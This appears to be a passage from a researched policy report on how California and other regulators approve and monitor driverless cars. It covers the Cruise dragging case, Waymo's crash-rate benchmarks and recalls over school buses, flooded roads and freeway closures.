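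Once a driverless car is in service, the routine reports contain even less about how it drives. If the car enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything or getting stuck, the company doesn't have to include the event in any routine report.

Police officers can fill part of this gap. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The regulation sets no fine for these notices, although news reports called them citations. The notices are useful mainly as records that come from outside the company.

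### What the DMV can check for itself

The deployment regulation does not include a DMV driving test, so the department's independent information comes mostly from other people who see the cars.

| Matter | What others can tell the DMV | What only the company can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness before approval | Outside experts' views of the safety case | Test results, simulations, records of failures |
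| Traffic violations | What police officers and the public saw | Violations that nobody saw |
| Crashes | Accounts from police, firefighters and witnesses | The car's camera footage, sensor data and decisions |
| Blocked roads | Complaints from cities and bus operators | Why the cars stopped and what remote staff did |
| Repairs | Whether the problem recurs | What the company changed and how it tested the change |

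If an incident appears in an online video or a credible report from the public, the DMV can also require the company to identify all incidents of the same type and hand over footage. It can suspend a company that doesn't respond or that submits incorrect or misleading information.

The DMV can also restrict a permit instead of suspending it, by reducing the fleet size, operational design domain (ODD) or operating hours, or by requiring a person in the car. A restriction can take effect immediately if the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV could complete an investigation. The freeway order of November 2026, for example, was a narrow restriction that left the rest of the service running. The company must submit data describing how it has fixed the problem to have a restriction lifted, so the DMV again depends partly on the company's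 account.

### Objections from companies and the Teamsters

Companies objected to several parts of the rules. Covington reports that commenters thought the required safety case went beyond the definition in UL 4600, an industry standard, and worried about outside reviewers seeing confidential material. The DMV kept the requirement and promised to bind reviewers by contract. Covington also thinks federal law might override the rules on equipment, such as the in-car indicator that shows when the ADS is driving, because NHTSA regulates vehicle design. Companies must also send similar reports to several agencies.

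The same rules opened a new market to truck developers. An Aurora spokesperson said the company was encouraged to see a regulatory path for driverless freight, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026). Kodiak said the rules provided clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

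CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reported that the Teamsters union is challenging the DMV's decision to allow these trucks. The union had earlier backed a bill to require a trained person in each one, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2023. Companies mostly want the DMV to require less before it grants a permit, but the union objects to granting permits for these trucks at all, so stricter testing requirements probably wouldn't satisfy it.

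### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how much a regulator depends on what a company discloses. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath it. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured, and pulling over, a common minimal risk manoeuvre, added to the harm.

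Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show the full video, but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff had relied on the video to show what happened, and nobody told the officials about the dragging.

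The DMV received a full copy on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars posed an unreasonable risk and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It let Cruise keep its permit to test with safety drivers. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its early crash reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

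The DMV had approved Cruise's service in advance, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order was in force. Neither ensured that officials quickly learned the most important fact about the crash. Firefighters knew the woman was under the car, but the best evidence of how she ended up where they found her was in Cruise's cameras and logs.

The 2026 rules give the DMV clearer powers to demand such material and to suspend a company that misleads it. But although a car must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, the regulation still sets no minimum for the time afterward, which is when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. In practice, companies record more than the minimum, and the DMV can ask for the extra data.

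### Requirements elsewhere

By early 2026, most other large markets also required some form of approval before driverless cars could carry the public. Several governments had scheduled further changes for later that year or 2027.

| Rules | Approval before deployment | Simulation as evidence | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulations | Yes, in countries that use type approval | Yes, if the toolchain is credible | Reports from the manufacturer on cars in use |
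| European Union | Yes | Yes, if the toolchain is credible | Reports of safety problems, with powers to restrict or withdraw vehicles |
| Britain | Yes, for both the vehicle and a driverless operator | Likely, though detailed rules were still to come | Continuing duties, investigations and sanctions |
| China | Yes, through national pilots and city permits | Yes, alongside track and road tests | Data recorders, incident reports and powers to suspend a pilot |
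| US federal government | No | No approval for it to count towards | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation that would cover automated driving more broadly than Regulation 157. It sent the draft to the UN's vehicle forum, which was due to vote in June. Under the draft, an authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management, review its safety case and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer would report on how the vehicle performs in use. The UN prepared a parallel version for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

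The EU's 2022 regulation, as adopted, limited each type of vehicle to 1,500 units a year, so it suited trials and small fleets better than mass production. Member states still control where approved vehicles may operate, so a company can have an approved car but no permission to use it in any city.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer standard than California's "unreasonable risk". The government's safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. That offence addresses what went wrong at Cruise more directly than suspending a permit does. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to introduce the full system in the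 second half of 2027.

China divides approval between levels of government. National ministries began a pilot programme for automated vehicles in November 2023, and in December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two car models, for use on set roads with a driver ready to take over. Robotaxi companies such as Baidu and Pony AI rely largely on permits from individual cities, which usually let them remove the safety driver in stages, as California does. A mandatory national standard for data recorders took effect in January 2026, while a broader safety standard for ADSs was still being prepared.

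The US federal government lets the states decide whether self-driving vehicles may drive on their roads. The government encourages companies to publish safety assessments, but Covington describes these as mostly high-level narratives that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on. The federal standards at issue in the Cybercab inquiry cover equipment, and none of them specifies how well an ADS must drive. Federal regulators therefore oversee the driving itself mainly by looking for defects in cars already on the road.

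### Approval in advance or recalls afterwards

People who favour advance approval argue that a recall usually comes only after somebody has been hurt. Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so one fault may be present in thousands of cars at once. The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise. A fleet the size of Waymo's in California now drives about 8 million miles in that time, so a fault that injured someone once every million miles would cause about eight injuries. Advance approval also makes a company commit to specific claims before it has a bad record to defend, and regulators can later hold the company to those claims.

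Supporters of self-certification and recalls reply that nobody can measure the risk of a fatal crash before deployment. A regulator who reads a description of a safety case knows less about the software than the engineers who wrote it, and approval may give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. Delay also means more injuries if the cars are safer than human drivers. At the human injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet that was 20 per cent safer would prevent about 15 reported injuries over 100 million miles. Companies can also fix a software fault across a fleet within days, much faster than garages could replace a faulty part in each car.

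The argument about delay holds only if the new cars are safer, which is in doubt when a company first applies. If they were 20 per cent more dangerous, the same 100 million miles would add about 15 injuries. A small, restricted deployment reduces the harm from being wrong in either direction, because it produces evidence from the road while few people are exposed. Companies can start this way voluntarily, as Waymo did in Denver, but a permit lets the regulator require it of companies that otherwise would not.

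Recalls are necessary even where regulators approve vehicles in advance, since approval won't catch every fault. They also depend on the company's honesty, because NHTSA can't order a remedy for a fault it doesn't know about. When Cruise's car dragged a woman in San Francisco, the company was subject to both state approval and federal recall powers, and it gave both regulators an incomplete account.

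## Do crash records bear out the approvals?

Once a driverless fleet is in service, its crashes show whether the company judged the risk correctly. So far only Waymo has published enough data to test this. On ordinary city streets its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it is not yet clear from the record how they compare on deaths.

### Waymo's published record

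Waymo's Safety Impact hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company produces the figures itself from the crash reports it must send to NHTSA, and publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, regardless of fault, and compares the total with what human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

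| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo gives, and the intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts. The intervals allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

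The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash. These are the main types that injured somebody:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
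| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front to rear. Head-on crashes are too few to judge, with nine airbag deployments where 13 were expected.

In September Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is 1,024 minus 183, so it is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it depends on how Waymo built the human benchmark.

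### Building a fair benchmark

Raw crash counts mislead because fleets grow. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. But *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that per-mile rates are comparable only when the roads, places and operating conditions also match.

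Crash rates for self-driving fleets and human drivers need to be in the same unit before they are compared. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts crashes the second way, per vehicle. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

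The comparison with human drivers also has to account for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars record even trivial contact, and in 41 per cent of the collisions it analysed for severity, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. Human drivers often settle such collisions privately. NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68 to include them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, the number avoided from 841 to about 513, and Waymo's reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

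The last step is to match the places where the fleet drives. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and divides each county into small areas. In simplified notation, the benchmark is

B = Σ wₐ × (human crashes in area a ÷ human miles in area a)

where wₐ is the share of the fleet's miles driven in area a.

Suppose human drivers in a city have one injury crash per million miles on slow streets and four on fast roads, and drive 20 per cent of their miles on slow streets. Their average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 crashes per million miles. If a geofence confines a robotaxi fleet to the slow streets, and it also has one injury crash per million miles there, its rate is 71 per cent below the city average even though it is no safer than human drivers on the same streets. Weighting the human rates by the fleet's mix of roads lowers the benchmark to 1, the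 same as the fleet's rate.

Waymo's weights remove this bias only between areas. If its cars kept to quiet side streets within an area while most other drivers used the main road, the benchmark would still include the main road. Waymo also can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. That probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo if its cars drive an unusually large share of their miles late at night, when human crash rates are higher.

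### What other researchers found

Waymo staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two of these papers. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. It also found an 85 per cent reduction in suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Peer reviewers can check a method and whether the conclusions follow from it, but they don't usually collect the data again.

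Insurance claims provide a measure of safety that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer equipment explains little of the advantage.

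The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the automated side, rather than adding missing crashes to the human side. They read the reports that companies had filed between July 2021 and December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Of 736 usable incidents, 159 passed or might have passed that test, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars.

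Waymo's own mileage for the period was about 50 million, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75). The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, based on two crashes. Some results for particular types of crash are much less certain. Waymo's cars appeared 40 per cent less likely to be rear-ended, but the interval just includes no difference, and three crashes with cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

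Teoh and colleagues did not adjust the human crash rate to match the roads where Waymo drives. Roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less accounted for 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes but 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and they accept that this difference in surroundings could explain part of the gap between the two rates. Correcting for it would require figures for human mileage by speed limit, which nobody has.

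In San Francisco the weighting seems to work the other way. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 across the urban area. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark would be about 4.6, still more than three times as high. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects Waymo's concentration in dense districts, where people crash more often per mile. A geofence can therefore make a fleet look worse as well as better. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent below even Teoh and colleagues' figure, which makes no allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's fleet therefore appears to have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the city, though the size of the difference depends on the benchmark.

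Injury figures are harder to interpret when many of the cars are empty, because an empty car has fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS analysis, 31 were empty. Jang, an independent researcher, looked at the more serious driverless crashes across all companies and found that 14 per cent of those with an empty car injured somebody, compared with 44 per cent of those with an occupied car and 66 per cent of comparable human crashes. Comparing only occupied cars shrinks the gap with human drivers by about 42 per cent. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. This suggests that the cars have fewer violent collisions as well as fewer passengers.

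### What the mix of crashes can reveal without mileage

Jang's study, also a preprint, compares types of crash rather than crash rates, so it doesn't need mileage data. It compares 828 driverless-car incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. In rear-end crashes serious enough to meet the study's threshold, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were the struck one (the interval is 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. The share of driverless-car crashes that happened while turning across oncoming traffic was between 23 and 46 per cent of the share among human crashes, depending on the definitions.

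The rear-end result is hard to explain by a choice of easy roads, since a car can run into the one ahead on any street. It could still make the cars look safer than they are if they brake abruptly and so get hit more often, although Jang sees no sign of this in the data. The result for turns is weaker, because a fleet whose route planner avoided difficult turns would also have few crashes in them.

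Jang used a language model to read the companies' accounts of each crash and found that its answers tended to reflect the companies' point of view. The recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified the automated car as the striking car in only seven of them. Jang therefore relied on the structured data for the rear-end finding. Any person or program reading these accounts faces the same difficulty, because the companies wrote them.

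### Why deaths remain unsettled

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the usual death rate partly because it counts every driver involved. At that rate, human drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

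Over 271 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes at the human rate rises to six. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower, Waymo could have been involved in at most one. If the human rate on the streets inside Waymo's geofence is half as high, which is plausible given their low speed limits, the expected number is three, and even a record of no fatal crashes would fall just short. Uncertainty about the human rate inside the geofence therefore makes it even harder to draw conclusions from so few crashes.

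Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Each of the three crashes in its most severe category may therefore have involved a serious injury or a death. The 95 per cent reduction is encouraging indirect evidence about deaths, because many of the errors that cause serious injuries can also kill, but a rare fault that is nearly always fatal might not show up in that figure.

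### Many software versions, one average

The 271 million miles also combine years of different software, several kinds of vehicle and a service area that kept growing. Waymo points out that research on automatic emergency braking similarly pools products from different manufacturers, and that recent miles dominate its total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of the service, but it is much less useful for judging the release on the road today. If one release were four times as dangerous as the average and drove 5 million miles before Waymo withdrew it, it would add about ten injury crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82 to 81 per cent.

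Successive editions of the data allow a rough check. Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026, and they drove another 50.7 million, almost a fifth of the new total, in the next three months. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes in both editions. If the benchmark for each city stayed the same, the cars had between 30 and 40 injury crashes in the newest quarter, where human drivers would have had about 200. There is no sign that the cars got worse as the fleet expanded, though a quarter may include several software releases.

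The record also doesn't cover most of the recent changes to Waymo's operational design domain. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles, and none of the five cities has much snow. It therefore supports the decision to let the cars drive on surface streets in those cities, but not the approval of freeway driving or of a first driverless winter in Denver. Outsiders can check that the cars did better than human drivers, but they can't check whether the approval process estimated the risk accurately, because Waymo hasn't published its reviewers' numerical predictions.

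### Why other companies have no comparable rate

NHTSA requires every company to report crashes, but no federal rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell how often the other companies' cars crash.

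Teoh and colleagues counted ten Zoox crashes, supervised and driverless combined, that a person would or might have reported to the police. Without Zoox's mileage, which is missing, that count can't show whether its crash rate was higher or lower than the human rate. Its rate would be more than twice the human rate if it drove 1 million miles in that time, but about a quarter of the human rate if it drove 10 million.

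Tesla's Austin service began after the period in which Jang and the IIHS team compared automated cars with human drivers. Calculating a crash rate for Tesla would require its mileage, split into trips with and without a monitor on board.

The federal order doesn't apply to crashes in China, so neither study covers the Chinese services of Baidu and Pony AI. A fair comparison of those services with human drivers would need a crash count based on a stated definition, the number of driverless kilometres, and the crash rate of human drivers in the same districts. Fleet sizes and lists of cities don't provide any of these, and American benchmarks would be a poor substitute because traffic and reporting habits differ.

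Local rules can supply the missing mileage data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) could compare Cruise with Waymo in San Francisco because both had reported driverless mileage to California's public utilities commission. The state's 2026 rules also require mileage reports, so researchers may be able to calculate crash rates for more companies there if the state publishes enough detail.

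### Is a lower average enough?

Even if average risk were measured perfectly, people would still dispute whether it is the right thing to measure. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that measuring average risk is necessary but insufficient. In one of their hypothetical cases, total deaths halve, but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but all the remaining ones happen because the cars roll through stop signs. They argue that the public would reasonably reject both outcomes.

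One objection concerns who bears the risk. A child at a bus stop gains nothing from safer intersections across town if the cars have made her own street more dangerous, and Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report for the principle that no category of road user should face increased harm. The other objection concerns conduct. The legal test is whether a driver took reasonable care on the occasion in question, so a motorist who ran a stop sign can't defend herself with her good record elsewhere. Violations that seldom end in a crash, such as passing stopped school buses, may also barely appear in the injury data.

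Those who favour the net measure reply that avoided injuries count just as much when nobody can identify the people spared. Waymo cites RAND modelling which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. On this view, a rule that put the distribution of injuries ahead of their total would leave more people hurt. Koopman and Widen answer that today's road users would have to accept risk for the sake of future ones. They also cite a 2018 survey in which people found automated cars tolerable only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

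Waymo's injury rate is about a fifth of its human benchmark, so it roughly meets that standard, if the benchmark is right. The published breakdown doesn't suggest that the cars have shifted risk onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, since injury crashes with each group fell by more than 80 per cent. But the hub has no separate figures for children, road workers or disabled people, the groups for whom Koopman and Widen fear a hidden increase in risk.

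The net measure is a good guide to whether a fleet should operate at all, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place. The two sides conflict most sharply after a fault is found and before it is repaired. Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026, and the company's own rates imply that replacing its whole fleet with human drivers for three weeks would have led to about 36 more injury crashes. Keeping the cars away from the places or hours where the fault matters would avoid most of those extra crashes and still protect the people whose risk doesn't show up in the average.

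## Why did approved cars still fail at school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes?

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove past stopped school buses, into flood water and along closed freeway lanes. Each time, the company changed its software or operating limits, but similar incidents followed. The most detailed public accounts are the defect reports that manufacturers must file with NHTSA when they recall a vehicle. Waymo wrote the ones about its cars, so the causes in them are the company's own findings. The reports describe what the cars did wrong but hardly mention the tests the software had passed, so outsiders mostly have to infer which step of the approval failed.

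### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses, but some drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September.

The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. An older feature moves the car forward when it is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car forward, past the flashing lights.

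An engineer who tested the two parts separately could reasonably have passed both. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before August, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average.

Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction before the next scheduled update, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction.

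The violations continued. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the remedy complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB is investigating a January 2026 incident in which Waymo cars passed a stopped bus with its lights on, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

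Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six. The total of 25 is about twice the 12 citations in Waymo's filing, which counted only citations the company had linked to this fault. Some of the other violations may not have led to citations. Others may have had a different cause, which would help explain why removing one cause did not end the violations. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later incidents.

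Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", which suggests that citations continued for some months after the correction. The period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it and acts on it. The first event in Waymo's own filing led to no citation. The statement is still some evidence of improvement, because the schools in both cities were by then watching for Waymo's cars.

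If the fix had failed completely, it would soon have been obvious. The 12 citations fell between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.6 a week. At that rate, two ordinary school weeks would bring about 3.3 citations, with only about a 4 per cent chance of none. If the fix had removed half the violations, it would take nearly four weeks to tell it apart from a perfect one. Waymo therefore didn't need a year of service to learn that some violations remained, though finding out why may have taken longer.

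### How a release could pass with this fault

Waymo has documented how the two pieces of software interacted but not why its release tests missed the interaction. One plausible explanation is that too few cars had run the release. If 5 per cent of the fleet had used it for the four weeks before the wider rollout, those cars would have received, on average, only a third of a citation at the later citation rate. They would have had about a 72 per cent chance of receiving none.

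The simulated tests may also have ended too soon. Children can take half a minute or more to board a bus, while the scenes in Waymo's public simulation benchmark last eight seconds. A test that ends soon after the car stops can't show that the car would have moved off 15 seconds later. Even a longer test, if it counted only collisions, would have passed a car that drove past a bus with no child in the road. Waymo's approval process includes a separate check on traffic law, so either that check didn't include the scenario or the software behaved differently in the check than on the road.

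In the filing, Waymo argues that the sensors and software that detect and avoid people kept working while a car passed a bus. That makes passing less dangerous, but not safe. If a child steps out from in front of the bus 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 miles an hour, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the child at about 12 miles an hour. The law requires drivers to wait because even an attentive driver may have too little time to stop. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison helps show how serious the fault was, but Koopman and Widen argue that a good average doesn't excuse a particular violation.

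### The officer behind the traffic

A car also set off too early in the crash behind one of the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the small car-news site AutoSpies, gives the fullest account. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to by hand. Crossing traffic then hid the officer for a moment. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

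Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies reports that Waymo filed the recall so late partly because it had been discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

The car had recognised the officer and obeyed the signal, so the likely weakness was memory. Software that replans every fraction of a second from current sensor data needs a separate record of instructions that still apply. Without one, it may treat an officer hidden behind a lorry as one who has left. A simulator could easily test this by hiding the officer for between one and 20 seconds and checking that the car stays put. But somebody has to think of that test first, so a missing scenario seems a likelier explanation than an unrealistic simulation. At the end of November, the correction had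 been in place for less than a month, too short a time to judge it.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The water was too deep to drive through. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo defines the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, the car will slow for such water but not stop.

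The same day, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its cars' maps so that the cars would not drive at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April the Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the automated driving system.

The filing describes this interim remedy only as limits on where and when the cars could drive and mentions no change to how they respond to water, although Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* called it a software update. A car that came to a flooded road in a place Waymo had not restricted would presumably still have slowed down and kept going. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

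In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because, CBS News reported, its cars were entering flooded streets despite the April restrictions. Waymo may have failed to identify those streets in time to restrict them, or they may have been slower streets, which the restrictions did not cover because the recall concerned only faster roads. In the first case, Waymo would need better warnings of where floods are likely, and in the second, restrictions on more roads.

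### What the car did with the warning

The San Antonio car detected the water, so a failure of perception explains little here, except that the software may have been unsure how deep the water was. The weakness was in what the car did next. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that the water is too deep. Stopping is the better choice when

p × (harm from driving into deep water) > (1 − p) × (harm from stopping needlessly)

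If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep is above about 2 per cent. If it is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Developers have good reason not to make cars stop for every puddle, because most wet patches are shallow and a car that stops needlessly on a 40 mph road may be hit from behind. Slowing down gives the sensors more time to judge the depth, but the car still has to stop if the depth remains unclear.

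Waymo hasn't said whether its software makes the choice in this way. It is a reasonable guess that the pass criterion was wrong, since the San Antonio car would have passed a test that rewarded it for detecting water and slowing down. The ODD may also have contributed. Waymo's limits could refer to weather and mapped places, but a flood depends on drains, slopes and the last hour's rain, so a car can encounter one in weather the ODD allows. After the incident, Waymo excluded conditions that often accompany floods, which was the best it could do quickly.

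Ten weeks earlier, Waymo had demonstrated its world model with a video of a simulated flood, the cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The video shows that engineers could generate such a scene, but not that they included one when testing the release on the road in April. A cul-de-sac would also be a poor substitute for a 40 mph road. At 40 mph, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet surface needs about 49 metres to stop, so it has to decide to stop long before it reaches the water. The test would also need to represent the water's depth and its effect on the tyres, which a generated video doesn't provide by itself.

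### A year on the freeways

Waymo began its first freeway service, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, in November 2025, according to CBS News. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first recall report on the subject, covers the incidents of April and May 2026. The figures for October and November come from news reports about the second, 26E086.

| Date | What the cars did | What followed |
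|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones | From 20 April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until its cars had better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June |
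| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo installed new software and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo narrowed the approved ODD on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered freeway lanes that a road crew had closed with cones | California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then left freeways nationwide |
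| 19 November | | Waymo filed a second freeway recall, without a remedy |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) also puts it in late July. The company probably returned in stages, with only some of its cars or trips on freeways at first. It had added Miami to its freeway service in May and added Austin in September, so it evidently considered the June remedy good enough to expand freeway service.

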